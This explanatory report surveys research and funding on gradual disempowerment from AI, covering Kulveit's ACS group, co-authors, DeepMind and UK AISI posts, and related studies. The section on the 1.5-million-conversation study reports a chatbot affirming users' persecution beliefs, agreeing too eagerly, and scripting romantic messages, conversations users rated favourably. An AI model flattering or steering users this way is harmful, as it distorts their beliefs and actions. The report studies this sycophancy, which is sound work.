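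Two satellite events took place around ICML 2026 in Seoul. The Foresight Institute's *After AGI* was about positive futures and spreading the benefits of powerful AI. On 5 July, the institute also hosted a workshop on AI and democracy with the Cooperative AI Foundation, supported by the Future of Life Institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes researchers, democracy practitioners and software developers discussing how AI could strengthen democratic decisions, with examples such as Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses conversations between citizens and a chatbot to develop legislation. Erkers's programme, Existential Hope, is part of the Foresight Institute, which creates a personal connection to the July 2025 workshop. But the democracy workshop was broad in scope, and neither event was part of the series.

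## The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University. ACS is the obvious place to look for people who moved to the subject in 2025, but its older work could easily be mistaken for new because Kulveit had made much the same argument before the paper appeared. ACS published its aims when it started, and Kulveit explained them at length in 2024, so we can compare the group before and after the paper.

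### A university group with a nonprofit beside it

Kulveit founded ACS after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) names Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak as the group's core and Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as its first collaborators. ACS belongs to the Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute within the university where physicists work alongside biologists and anthropologists.

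A nonprofit also supported the group, which let it pay competitive salaries and gave it more flexibility. The founders still wanted to be part of a university because they hoped that academic critics would help them keep to good norms, and that people could work on alignment without giving up an academic career. ACS could also supervise master's and doctoral students. It was already fully funded in 2022, so it didn't need a new topic to get started.

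The founders didn't name the nonprofit in their announcement. By 2025, Epistea was receiving SFF's grants for ACS, but Epistea and ACS aren't the same organisation. Working out what ACS spends would require the accounts of both Epistea and the university, since either could be paying a given researcher.

### A problem at every boundary

ACS started from the idea of an "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such boundaries exist between an AI system and the company that builds it, between the company and its government, and between the government and its citizens. Each has its own alignment problem, and most researchers work on only one. A typical plan is to align the first powerful AI with its creators and assume that it will then handle matters such as politics.

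This works if the problems are independent or nearly so, but the founders thought there was a good chance that the problems interact strongly. One of their examples was an AI that is very good at modelling and persuading people. Even if its developer controlled it perfectly, its use could still change domestic politics and relations between countries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about existential risk from AI, objected in a comment on the announcement. He thought the boundary between developers and a single AI was far harder and more lethal than any other. In his view, the fact that labs might leak their code and governments didn't know what was going on had little to do with the technical challenge of building an AGI that doesn't destroy the world.

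If he is right, a society that fails at that one boundary won't survive to deal with the others. But this is mostly a reason to work on that boundary first. It doesn't show that success there would carry over to the others, and gradual disempowerment is roughly what could happen if developers solved their part and nobody solved the rest.

### Agents made of other agents

The group's most ambitious project was a theory of "hierarchical agency", or agents composed of other agents, such as firms made of employees or states made of citizens. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Kulveit counts something as an agent if describing it in terms of what it wants and believes is short and useful. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. A company, its departments and its employees all pass this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably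 doesn't, because nothing coordinates it.

The larger agent is not necessarily the more powerful one. Kulveit gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has only a little agency of its own.

Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Kulveit wanted an equally good account of the vertical relation between a whole and its parts. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan 2024), he used the example of a cult to explain why this is difficult. Intuitively, the cult gains agency and its members lose it. But the members approve of their actions, and their wishes match the cult's very well, so a model that only checks whether people get what they want would not detect a problem. In a family that works well, by contrast, both the family and its members gain agency.

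*Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) sets three requirements for a theory of hierarchical agency. The theory must use the same type of mathematical object at every level, so that it still applies when agents combine into a larger agent and that agent joins others. It must be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels. It must also represent goals, including those one level has about another, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees.

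Existing theories each have gaps. Social choice theory, which covers voting, describes how individual preferences combine into a group decision, but it can't easily represent a state's wish for more patriotic citizens. In market models, the market and its traders influence each other, but people also influence each other in many ways besides bidding. Kulveit had more hope for active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the gap between what a brain predicts and what it senses, but in November 2024 he was still looking for the theory he wanted.

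A commenter on the post doubted that mathematics was the right tool, since economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining many partial methods. Kulveit replied that a formal theory would help people specify how values should be allowed to change, in a way that holds up better as AI becomes more intelligent. That may be true, but the commenter's doubt is reasonable for gradual disempowerment, because the 2025 paper argues in ordinary language, with examples from economics and history, and doesn't depend on such a theory.

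### From firms and states to gradual disempowerment

Neither idea implies by itself that people will lose influence. The argument also needs the premise that large agents treat people well partly because they need them. Kulveit put these pieces together in the interview with Filan in May 2024, eight months before the paper. An imaginary insurance company with 1,000 employees shows how they fit:

1. The insurer is an agent with aims of its own, such as growth, but it does nearly all its thinking with its employees' brains.
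2. It therefore has a reason to keep them reasonably happy. They can quit, strike or refuse to do something they find shameful.
3. AI takes over the claims department, then pricing, then most of management. The insurer keeps its name, its owners and its aims, so it is still the same agent.
4. The 50 people who remain have little to bargain with, and the insurer has less reason to care what they want.

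The same can happen in a ministry or an army, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its user asked.

The interfaces between systems matter here because, Kulveit and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper, using one system to repair another can simply move the problem from one to the other. If the state supports the insurer's former employees, it meets their immediate needs, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control of the state also makes it more exposed to whatever is influencing the voters.

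These examples show that repairs can backfire, but not that they usually do. Societies have often had some success using one institution to restrain another, and we can't infer from the structure of the problem how often this will work with AI.

Filan objected to Kulveit's comparison with oil states by citing Norway and Australia, which are rich in resources and quite democratic. Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions before the resource money arrived, and that he expected a correlation with exceptions.

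The reply defends the mechanism but seems to weaken the forecast. Today's democracies would also have decent institutions before the AI money arrived, so by the same reasoning many of them should turn out like Norway. A defender would have to say that Norway's government still needs Norwegians as officials, soldiers and police, whereas governments under gradual disempowerment wouldn't need their citizens for these jobs. This is plausible, but it would make oil states weaker evidence for or against the forecast than they first appear.

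### How many people work there

ACS has been small throughout, and the people associated with it have not all worked there full-time.

| Date | People | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kulveit and Gavenčiak, with two initial collaborators | Hierarchical agency, people with conflicting wishes, ecosystems of AI services |
| 2023 | About four full-time equivalents, by an outside estimate | Interactions between language models |
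| May 2024 | Kulveit, Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm and Clem von Stengel, with Nora Ammann as an affiliate | Agents with limited rationality, experiments on language models |
| October 2025 | A "small team", hiring for three kinds of post | Gradual disempowerment, psychology of language models |

The affiliations listed on the 2025 paper are a poor measure of ACS's staff. Ammann had been a half-time researcher and research manager at ACS while developing PIBBSS, a fellowship programme she co-founded. By May 2024 she had moved mainly to PIBBSS, and on the paper she listed ACS only as her second affiliation. Raymond Douglas listed only Telic Research on the paper but later described himself on his forum profile as a researcher at ACS.

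On 23 October 2025, Kulveit (2025), in *ACS is hiring*, advertised several full-time posts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The contracts were for one or two years, at $80,000 to $300,000. There were three roles:

- A gradual disempowerment research fellow, who could do economic modelling, historical analysis or theoretical work on systems of many agents.
- A researcher on the psychology and sociology of language models, to help run studies of how models see themselves, how they behave in groups and how ideologies spread between them.
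- A machine learning researcher, to turn broad ideas about AI psychology into concrete experiments.

Only the first role was explicitly about gradual disempowerment. In the comments, ACS Research said it expected close teamwork on the psychology of language models, with somewhat looser connections to gradual disempowerment. It also said the group was small enough for anyone to join in anything that interested them, which makes staff time hard to divide by subject. For instance, a study of how ideologies spread between AI systems would count as psychology by job title, but could easily bear on the cultural part of the disempowerment argument.

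ACS probably had roughly five to seven researchers at the end of 2025. This estimate assumes that the four regular members from 2024 stayed, and it also counts Douglas and possibly one or two others, such as students. Filling each advertised role once would bring the total to between eight and ten in 2026. Both figures could be off by several people, because researchers come and go and ACS was offering fairly short contracts.

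Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that five to ten full-time equivalents work on aligning institutions, markets and cultures as well as individual AI systems. Kulveit is one of six people and organisations it names in this category. The estimate is only a loose check on the size of ACS, which could have eight staff and still contribute only two or three people to the category, because his colleagues' work on the psychology of language models would mostly fall outside it.

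ACS seems to have had about one to two full-time equivalents working on gradual disempowerment in 2025. Kulveit and Douglas finished the paper, helped organise two workshops and mentored a MATS scholar, but Kulveit also led the rest of the group. The new fellow would barely change this estimate, because applications were still open in late October and even someone who started on 1 December would have added only a twelfth of a full-time equivalent for the year.

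The baseline for 2024 is also above zero. Kulveit and his co-authors were looking up statistics for the paper in mid-December and had presumably been discussing it for some time before that. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is therefore probably closer to one person than two.

### What ACS published next

The shorter paper at ICML in July 2025 presented the original argument to a new audience. In May, Douglas (2025) wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* that much of the interest in the original paper had been about solutions, and that more formal follow-up work was coming. In the meantime, he listed projects that he would pursue if he had far more time or would like somebody else to do well. Kulveit, Duvenaud and Krueger commented on it.

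Four months after the paper, Douglas, one of its two lead authors, had a long list of projects and not enough time to try them. He thought that a smart and motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. The list can help recruit people, but it consists of project ideas rather than research findings.

ACS researchers also had experimental results that bear on the economic part of the argument. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, tested whether language models favour text written by language models. Gavenčiak, Böhm and Kulveit were three of the six authors. The experiment followed the design of studies of hiring discrimination, in which employers receive applications that differ only in a detail such as the ethnicity suggested by the applicant's name. A model had to choose between two items, such as consumer products or academic papers,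 one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item described by a language model.

If companies let AI systems choose suppliers or screen applicants, a bias like this would put people who write for themselves at a disadvantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects companies to delegate such decisions. The study tests one way in which people could start to lose economic influence, but it doesn't show that they would lose it across the economy as a whole, so it counts as adjacent work.

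A machine-written description might simply be better, in which case a careful human would prefer it too, and calling the preference a bias would be misleading. The choice of human judges therefore matters a great deal, and the team returned to it, along with the choice of datasets, in a published reply to a critic.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) later reanalysed the experiment by comparing which model wrote each description with which model made the choice, and detected no extra preference for a model's own writing. The models' shared preference for machine-written text is less worrying for competition between AI companies, since a model doesn't seem to favour its maker's products in this way. It's arguably worse for people, because an employer couldn't remove the disadvantage just by switching to another company's model. Applicants could ask a model to rewrite their text,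 but they would then depend on AI whenever an AI assessed their applications.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025, but its preprint came out in July 2024, and the team was using ACS's own software for experiments on language models by December 2023. Because academic publishing is slow, the 2025 publication isn't evidence of a new ACS project or a change in the group's priorities that year.

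### A new direction or a better name?

Most of the paper's ideas were old. In a footnote to the 2022 announcement, the founders expected powerful agents such as institutions to persist even if what they run on "gradually changes from humans to machines". This is the same idea as the third step of the insurance example, and it appeared more than two and a half years before the paper. The announcement also proposed research on ecosystems of AI services in which no single agent can take over. The paper's call for "ecosystem alignment" clearly continues that proposal.

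In May 2024, Kulveit told Filan that ACS was mostly working on the mathematics of agents with limited rationality and on experiments in which language models negotiate or combine their preferences. He mentioned the loss of human influence as one reason to want a theory of hierarchical agency, but didn't present it as a project of its own. He also said that the group was overstretched. By late 2025, ACS had organised workshops on gradual disempowerment and was advertising a post with the term in its title.

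ACS had also broadened its methods. Kulveit had told Filan that the group concentrated on questions where physics, mathematics, complex systems or machine learning could help, and gave legal systems as an example of a subject it would leave to others. But the 2025 paper has a section on how AI could affect the legal system. The new fellow was free to work on economic history, whereas someone hired in 2023 might have built models of boundedly rational agents.

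The better-known name probably helped as well. In November 2024, Kulveit worried that the group's work had drifted so far from the usual discussion of AI safety that funders found it incomprehensible. Two months later he had a version that needed no new mathematics and that a general reader could follow. This could make the same research easier to fund, so a larger grant to ACS after January 2025 would not by itself show that the group was doing more on gradual disempowerment.

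On balance, ACS changed direction only modestly. It took an argument that had been in the background since 2022, named it and made it a separate line of work for one or two people. The psychology of language models was arguably at least as important a growth area for the group, with two of the three advertised roles. It is also easier to study, because researchers can run quick experiments on language models but can't set up a society without human labour to observe the effects.

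## Other research groups and posts

*Gradual Disempowerment* has five authors besides Kulveit. All five already had jobs when the paper came out, and there is little sign that it created new posts for them, though some changed how they spent their time. Other groups, including Google DeepMind, took up parts of the subject under different names.

### The paper's other authors

David Duvenaud made the clearest change of subject. He spent a sabbatical in 2023 and 2024 leading Anthropic's Alignment Evaluations team. According to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, he now works mainly on "civilizational alignment", or what it would take to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests after AGI. This is the same problem the paper addresses, so it counts as direct work, but he did not take a new job to do it. *David Duvenaud*, a profile from the Canadian AI safety nonprofit LawZero, lists his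 associate professorship at Toronto, a national AI chair and the co-directorship of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, none of which depends on his working on this problem. With an institute to help run, he probably can't spend much more than half his time on one research problem, even his main one.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 21 August 2025, Duvenaud said that ordinary research on losing control of AI was still massively short of investment. He thought research on gradual disempowerment was even shorter of investment, but that progress was much harder. In a forum comment, he called it "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". This may partly explain why there are so few posts, since an institute can't easily advertise a job if nobody knows what the new researcher should do. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he was an amateur in the relevant fields and hoped to bait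 historians, economists and sociologists into doing better.

Raymond Douglas is also affiliated with Telic Research and the University of Toronto, but the estimate for ACS already includes him, so he shouldn't be counted again.

David Krueger, of the Montreal AI institute Mila, probably spent only weeks on the subject in 2025, mentoring a MATS scholar and commenting on Douglas's list of projects. Nora Ammann helped organise the July workshop, but her job at ARIA doesn't count as work on the subject, because ARIA is a funder with much wider interests.

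Deger Turan ran Metaculus and was also affiliated with the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) describes gradual disempowerment as one of the institute's streams of work. The institute also develops *Talk to the City*, a free tool that uses language models to group similar arguments in large collections of opinions. A city could use it to find out what residents think about a new tram line without reducing their answers to yes or no. That might strengthen democratic control, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend, but a city would want such a tool anyway, so it counts as broad work. Turan's main direct project was an index of gradual disempowerment.

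### Forethought and three smaller neighbours

Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, studies how to handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. It started in mid-2024, before the paper came out, so it can't have been founded in response. Its *About us* page lists 13 people, nine of them researchers. Their subjects include sharing the wealth that AI creates, using AI to improve collective reasoning, and the rights of digital minds, so the group as a whole is adjacent to research on gradual disempowerment.

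Some of Forethought's work addressed gradual disempowerment directly. Tom Davidson wrote "Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment" in 2025, which Collins describes as rough notes that test the limits of the thesis. Rose Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours an interview about how automating human labour could break the political system. Douglas also spoke at a Forethought seminar.

The staff disagreed about how much more to do. One of them thought people would probably foresee the worst scenarios and act, especially with AI to advise them. To this person, the likelier scenarios seemed more alien than bad, and the bad ones looked very hard to prevent. A critic replied that foresight isn't enough if every company or country loses by acting alone. The critic is right, as the history of climate policy shows, but the bad scenarios still look very hard to prevent. If anything, a researcher is less useful on a problem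 that people can foresee and still can't stop.

Forethought probably contributed a few months of one researcher's time to direct work on gradual disempowerment in 2025. Counting all nine of its researchers would overstate its modest interest in the topic and make it appear to be the largest group in the field.

The Meaning Alignment Institute does related work on changing institutions together with the AI systems they use. The Windfall Trust works broadly on the economic disruption that AI may cause. People were worrying about mass unemployment from AI long before 2025.

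Workshop Labs is harder to classify because its aim of keeping people economically useful is close to the paper's main concern, but building a product isn't research. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the Duvenaud interview, it wants to prolong the period in which AI complements human workers by letting people create and own digital "clones" of their expertise. An accountant, for example, could rent out a system that works the way she does. This would protect her only while her clone had expertise that a general model lacked, since nobody would need the clone after that.

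Lists by outsiders suggest that few organisations work on the subject. In its profile, 80,000 Hours names ACS, Forethought, Coefficient Giving and the research organisation Rethink Priorities as places where people might be able to do relevant research. Collins names four organisations that work on the risk or at least note it. Two of them are ACS and the AI Objectives Institute, where some of the paper's authors already worked. For the other two, his only evidence is general statements about people becoming dependent on AI. ACS is the only organisation on both lists.

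### New posts at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for a scientist in London to study what comes after AGI. The notice, *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, listed machine consciousness, the path from AGI to superintelligence, and the effect of AGI on the foundations of human society as topics. DeepMind reused the title for three later notices and added a version for social scientists in June 2026.

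| Date of notice | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Path to superintelligence, machine consciousness, foundations of society |
| Removed 2 October 2025 | Path to superintelligence, foundations of society |
| Closing 15 December 2025 | Political, economic, social and cultural effects of AGI |
| 3 March 2026 | Technical paths for AI development, and what speeds them up or limits them |
| 18 June 2026 | Political institutions, sociology, economics, law, human relationships |

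By December, Google DeepMind was advertising for a researcher to study much the same areas as *Gradual Disempowerment* and to build ways to measure how AGI affects society. In a second notice, *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026), it kept these duties and asked for two years of research experience in a field such as law, economics or sociology. Neither notice used the term "gradual disempowerment" or described a lasting loss of human influence, so the posts count as adjacent to research on the topic.

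The paper may have influenced the later notices. DeepMind's Iason Gabriel was due to speak on resisting disempowerment twelve days before the December deadline, so at least one person there knew the argument well. But the April notice has a simpler explanation. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* reported that DeepMind had just published a long report on AGI safety, which included "structural risks" among its four main areas. Almost anyone asked how a technology might change society would also list politics, economics and culture.

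404 Media also argued that talk of AGI is useful marketing for AI companies. That suspicion is fair for a single job advert with science-fiction themes, but less convincing for Google DeepMind, which kept advertising posts for 14 months and shifted its focus from machine consciousness towards law and political institutions. The company also looked for a communications lead for its post-AGI research, which suggests that the team expected to have results to publicise.

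It is unclear from the notices how many people Google DeepMind hired. The three from 2025 could be separate vacancies, or one vacancy that took most of a year to fill. Anyone who applied in December would have started in 2026, so the posts may have added one or two people to adjacent research in 2025 and a few more the year after. The March notice shouldn't be included, despite its title, because DeepMind wanted someone to develop scaling laws, which describe how AI improves with more computing power or data, and to study the limits of AI progress.

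### The British government's institute

The UK AI Security Institute has several teams whose names sound relevant. Its Societal Impacts team was hiring in June 2026, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The Institute's job advert, *Research Engineer*, lists the team's risk areas as criminal activity, loss of trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away money or secrets). These are mostly things that bad actors do with AI, or that AI does to individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without a bad actor.

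The AI Security Institute's Strategic Awareness team briefs officials on where AI is heading. *Research Scientist*, an undated job notice for the team, lists labour markets and loss of control among many possible research subjects. A researcher there could write a paper on gradual disempowerment, or just as easily spend the year on another subject, such as forecasting chip supplies.

The Societal Resilience team comes closest to gradual disempowerment. The UK AI Security Institute defines the team's area as risks that emerge when advanced AI is widely deployed and interacts with economic and social structures. This definition could cover the whole of Kulveit's argument, but the institute gives more immediate examples, such as operators who rely on wrong outputs and cyberattacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems. All three teams count as broad. They employ people who could switch to gradual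 disempowerment quickly if asked, which has some value, but the government doesn't seem to have asked.

### What happens in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest empirical study from this network. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Douglas and Duvenaud. They studied how often conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt values that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

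Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature, which she wouldn't do on reflection. Or she might keep her own view but send the council a letter, written by the chatbot, that doesn't express it. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by this definition.

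The team analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with hardly any bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot or being in a crisis.
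3. The larger model described what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, so that the researchers could read summaries without seeing anybody's conversation.

The ratings measure potential harm, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The team also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the chatbot had written. It found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

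Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use and so lowered the average. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. The usual problem was that the chatbot agreed too eagerly with users' existing beliefs, rather than inventing falsehoods.

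The accuracy of the ratings is a weak point. The larger model came within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The figures for rare, severe cases could therefore be inaccurate, though only a very large error would mean that such cases are common.

Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, although changes in who sent feedback could explain that. The ratings matter more for gradual disempowerment than the frequencies, because if a company trains its chatbot to win approval, and people approve of being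 flattered or told what to do, the company has a commercial reason to disempower them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pattern throughout society.

The study also suggests how disempowerment could spread from individuals to institutions. Before companies replace people with AI, they will probably use teams of people and AI. If these teams outcompete others because they are faster, but their output reflects the users' values less well, more and more important work will diverge from what people want. The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because its data come from private users of one chatbot, Claude. Relying on Claude to write love letters doesn't reduce a person's influence over the government. Testing the argument would require similar data from ministries or large companies, which are less likely to share their conversations.

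### Can a chatbot lock in what its users believe?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feedback loop in which people and language models learn from each other could make a population permanently confident in false beliefs. Qiu also described this loop at the July workshop.

Their mathematical model has one chatbot and a number of users who all want to estimate the same quantity, say the depth of a lake:

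1. Each user makes a measurement with some random error and tells the chatbot what they now believe and how sure they are.
2. The chatbot combines these beliefs. It gives each user a weight λ₁, where 1 would mean taking the user's stated confidence at face value.
3. Each user reads the chatbot's answer and gives it a weight λ₂. They treat it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they said earlier.
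4. The users report their new, more confident beliefs, and the loop repeats.

With N agents, including the chatbot, each trip around the loop multiplies old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the true depth. If it's above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements keep arriving at the same slow rate and soon become negligible. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1. In 15 simulated runs with a factor of 0.9, the group's estimate approached the truth. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong answer.

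The theorem shows that the group has no chance of reaching exactly the right answer, but it doesn't give the size of the error, which may be very small. If 100 people make independent and unbiased measurements, even the average of their first attempts will typically be off by only about a tenth of one person's error. Nobody would mind being locked into an estimate of a lake's depth that is off by two centimetres. The result becomes worrying when users start with a shared bias, or when the belief concerns something like slavery, where early agreement isn't evidence of being right. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking works against the loop.

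The team then replaced the numbers with opinions. It gave 100 copies of a small language model different views on four questions from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which only summarised their own opinions. After many rounds, the group's views had clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1 on all four questions. On one question, an evenly divided group moved to about 0.9. This shows that the loop can operate through ordinary language, but it is weaker evidence about people, who have other sources of information and can resist an authority in ways that a small model told to trust it doesn't.

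The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The team sorted millions of concepts from these conversations into a tree and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. The main test covered morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, users' ideas should lose diversity faster after each new version of the model, because the new version has learned from more recent users.

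The results were mixed:

- Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- The trend bent downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new version.
- Among the most active 1% of users, new versions went with lower diversity on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two. It narrowly missed on the main one.

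The bends are the best evidence, because most other influences change gradually and wouldn't coincide with a new version. But new versions differ in many ways. One that was better at homework essays, for example, might attract more similar questions without changing anyone's mind. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, run either by AI companies or by researchers using a browser extension that alters chatbot answers.

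Lock-in also differs from the cultural concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is that culture will drift away from people as machines produce more of it. Qiu's team worries instead that culture will get stuck on what people already believe. In both cases people lose their ability to change the culture they live in, which makes the study adjacent to work on gradual disempowerment. The study is also poor evidence of a new priority, because most of the work must have been under way before *Gradual Disempowerment* was released. ICML 2025, which accepted the study, closed its submissions at the end of January, within days of that release.

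### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

In August 2025, Duvenaud told Wiblin that Turan and others were trying to make a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Funders and governments that want to act on gradual disempowerment need a way to tell whether it is happening. Duvenaud saw the index as basic groundwork because claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are too vague to check.

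Choosing what to count is difficult. Suppose AI drafts 10% of a ministry's decisions one year and 60% a few years later. People may have lost no influence if the minister reads the drafts and rejects the bad ones, but they have lost a great deal if she signs everything because she no longer understands it. The share is 60% in both cases. Anyone building an index to distinguish them would have to establish what people wanted and what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Duvenaud mentioned both problems and didn't claim to have solved either. Employment is easier to measure, but he doubted that the share of people with jobs was the right thing to ask about.

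The project had little public output a year later. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, and none was about gradual disempowerment. The AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions, tracks how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030. The AGI 2030 Readiness Index has eight questions about whether the world would be prepared for AGI by then. The third covers threats to American democracy. The diffusion index could provide part of what Turan needs, but it measures how much people use AI, which would rise whether or not they stayed in control.

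*Tracking AI Influence* is a small website, unconnected to the index Duvenaud described, intended to collect indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. AHA Labs, which presents gradual disempowerment as its main concern, said in 2026 that science still had no reliable way to measure it. AHA Labs wants to develop one, so it has a reason to emphasize the lack of one, but the state of the Metaculus project supports its claim.

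### Forecasting with a model from 1930

Duvenaud's other technical project tries to avoid choosing indicators in advance. Instead of asking what share of people will have jobs in 2035, a researcher could ask a language model to write newspaper headlines from that year. The hard part is knowing whether to believe them. Duvenaud's answer, which he explained to Wiblin, is to practise on the past:

1. Train a model only on text from before a certain date, such as the end of 1930.
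2. Build a method for getting forecasts out of it, and measure how likely it considers real headlines from 1940.
3. Improve the method until its forecasts of the known past are as good as possible.
4. Apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025, and ask about 2035.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, had proposed this on the same podcast about a year and a half earlier. Duvenaud worked on it with Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT models.

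This project has got much further than the index. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a language model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which they describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (fragments of words) from English books, newspapers, patents and court cases published before 1931. They knew of no larger model of this kind.

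In the first forecasting test, the team measured how badly the model predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. It predicted events after 1930 less well than earlier ones, with a marked decline for the 1950s and 1960s and then a plateau. That is roughly what one would hope for from a model with no information about the future. But the test only shows that the model predicts descriptions of future events less well, and a useful forecaster would have to assign higher probability to what really happened than to plausible alternatives.

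Some modern text also got into the training data because it was misdated or appeared in a later editor's footnotes. As a result, the model can describe Roosevelt's New Deal and has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is a serious flaw for forecasting, because a "prediction" of the Cold War could just be a leaked fact. Levine and colleagues were working on better filters and training a model about as capable as GPT-3, which they hoped to release in the summer of 2026.

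Even with a perfect filter, a method that does well on the years from 1930 to 1980 has only been tested in a world where governments and companies needed people for almost everything. Kulveit and colleagues predict gradual disempowerment when that stops being true, so the method might fail on the question Duvenaud wants to answer. It could still help with the years before then, when there may be time to act.

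The announcement presents the model as a way to study AI in general, including whether a model can invent things or learn to program without having heard of computers. Duvenaud discussed it as a response to gradual disempowerment, but the project also has a purpose apart from that, so it counts as adjacent to this research.

### Who wrote the research

Author lists help show how many people these groups contributed. The chatbot study, the lock-in study and the 1930 model have ten different authors between them. Duvenaud worked on two of the three, and Douglas on one. The other eight include two Anthropic employees and four people who were probably studying lock-in before the paper came out. None of the three projects is direct work, though they are among the most substantial research in the area.

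Direct research outside ACS in 2025 probably came to between one and two full-time equivalents (FTE). Duvenaud accounts for about 0.5 FTE. Forethought, Turan's index and the occasional work of Krueger and Ammann might add another 0.5 to 1 FTE, and small groups such as AHA Labs a little more. The total is a guess based on how people describe their work and what they published, and one full-time researcher whom nobody has written about would change it noticeably.

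## Grants made

ACS relies at least partly on donors, unlike the teams at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The best public record of donations to ACS is the list of recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round. SFF recommended $34.33 million in that round, including $706,000 (2.1%) for ACS. It recommended more for only 16 of the nearly 90 recipients.

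This is a lot of money for a group of five to seven researchers. At the salaries ACS advertised that October, it would pay one person for two to nine years, ignoring rent, computing and other costs. It's less clear whether SFF was paying for research on gradual disempowerment, which depends partly on how SFF arrives at its figures.

### How the S-Process works

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained the central step, in which an algorithm lets the evaluators take turns handing out money. In outline:

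1. Each evaluator states how useful each further dollar to an applicant would be. The first $200,000 might be very useful because it keeps a group's founders employed, the next $200,000 less so, and anything above that nearly useless.
2. Tallinn does the same for the evaluators. He states how useful it would be to let each of them direct each further dollar.
3. The algorithm goes round the evaluators in turn. On each turn, it gives some of that evaluator's money to the applicant where the evaluator thinks it would do the most good.
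4. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their numbers until their last meeting. Tallinn can then make final adjustments.

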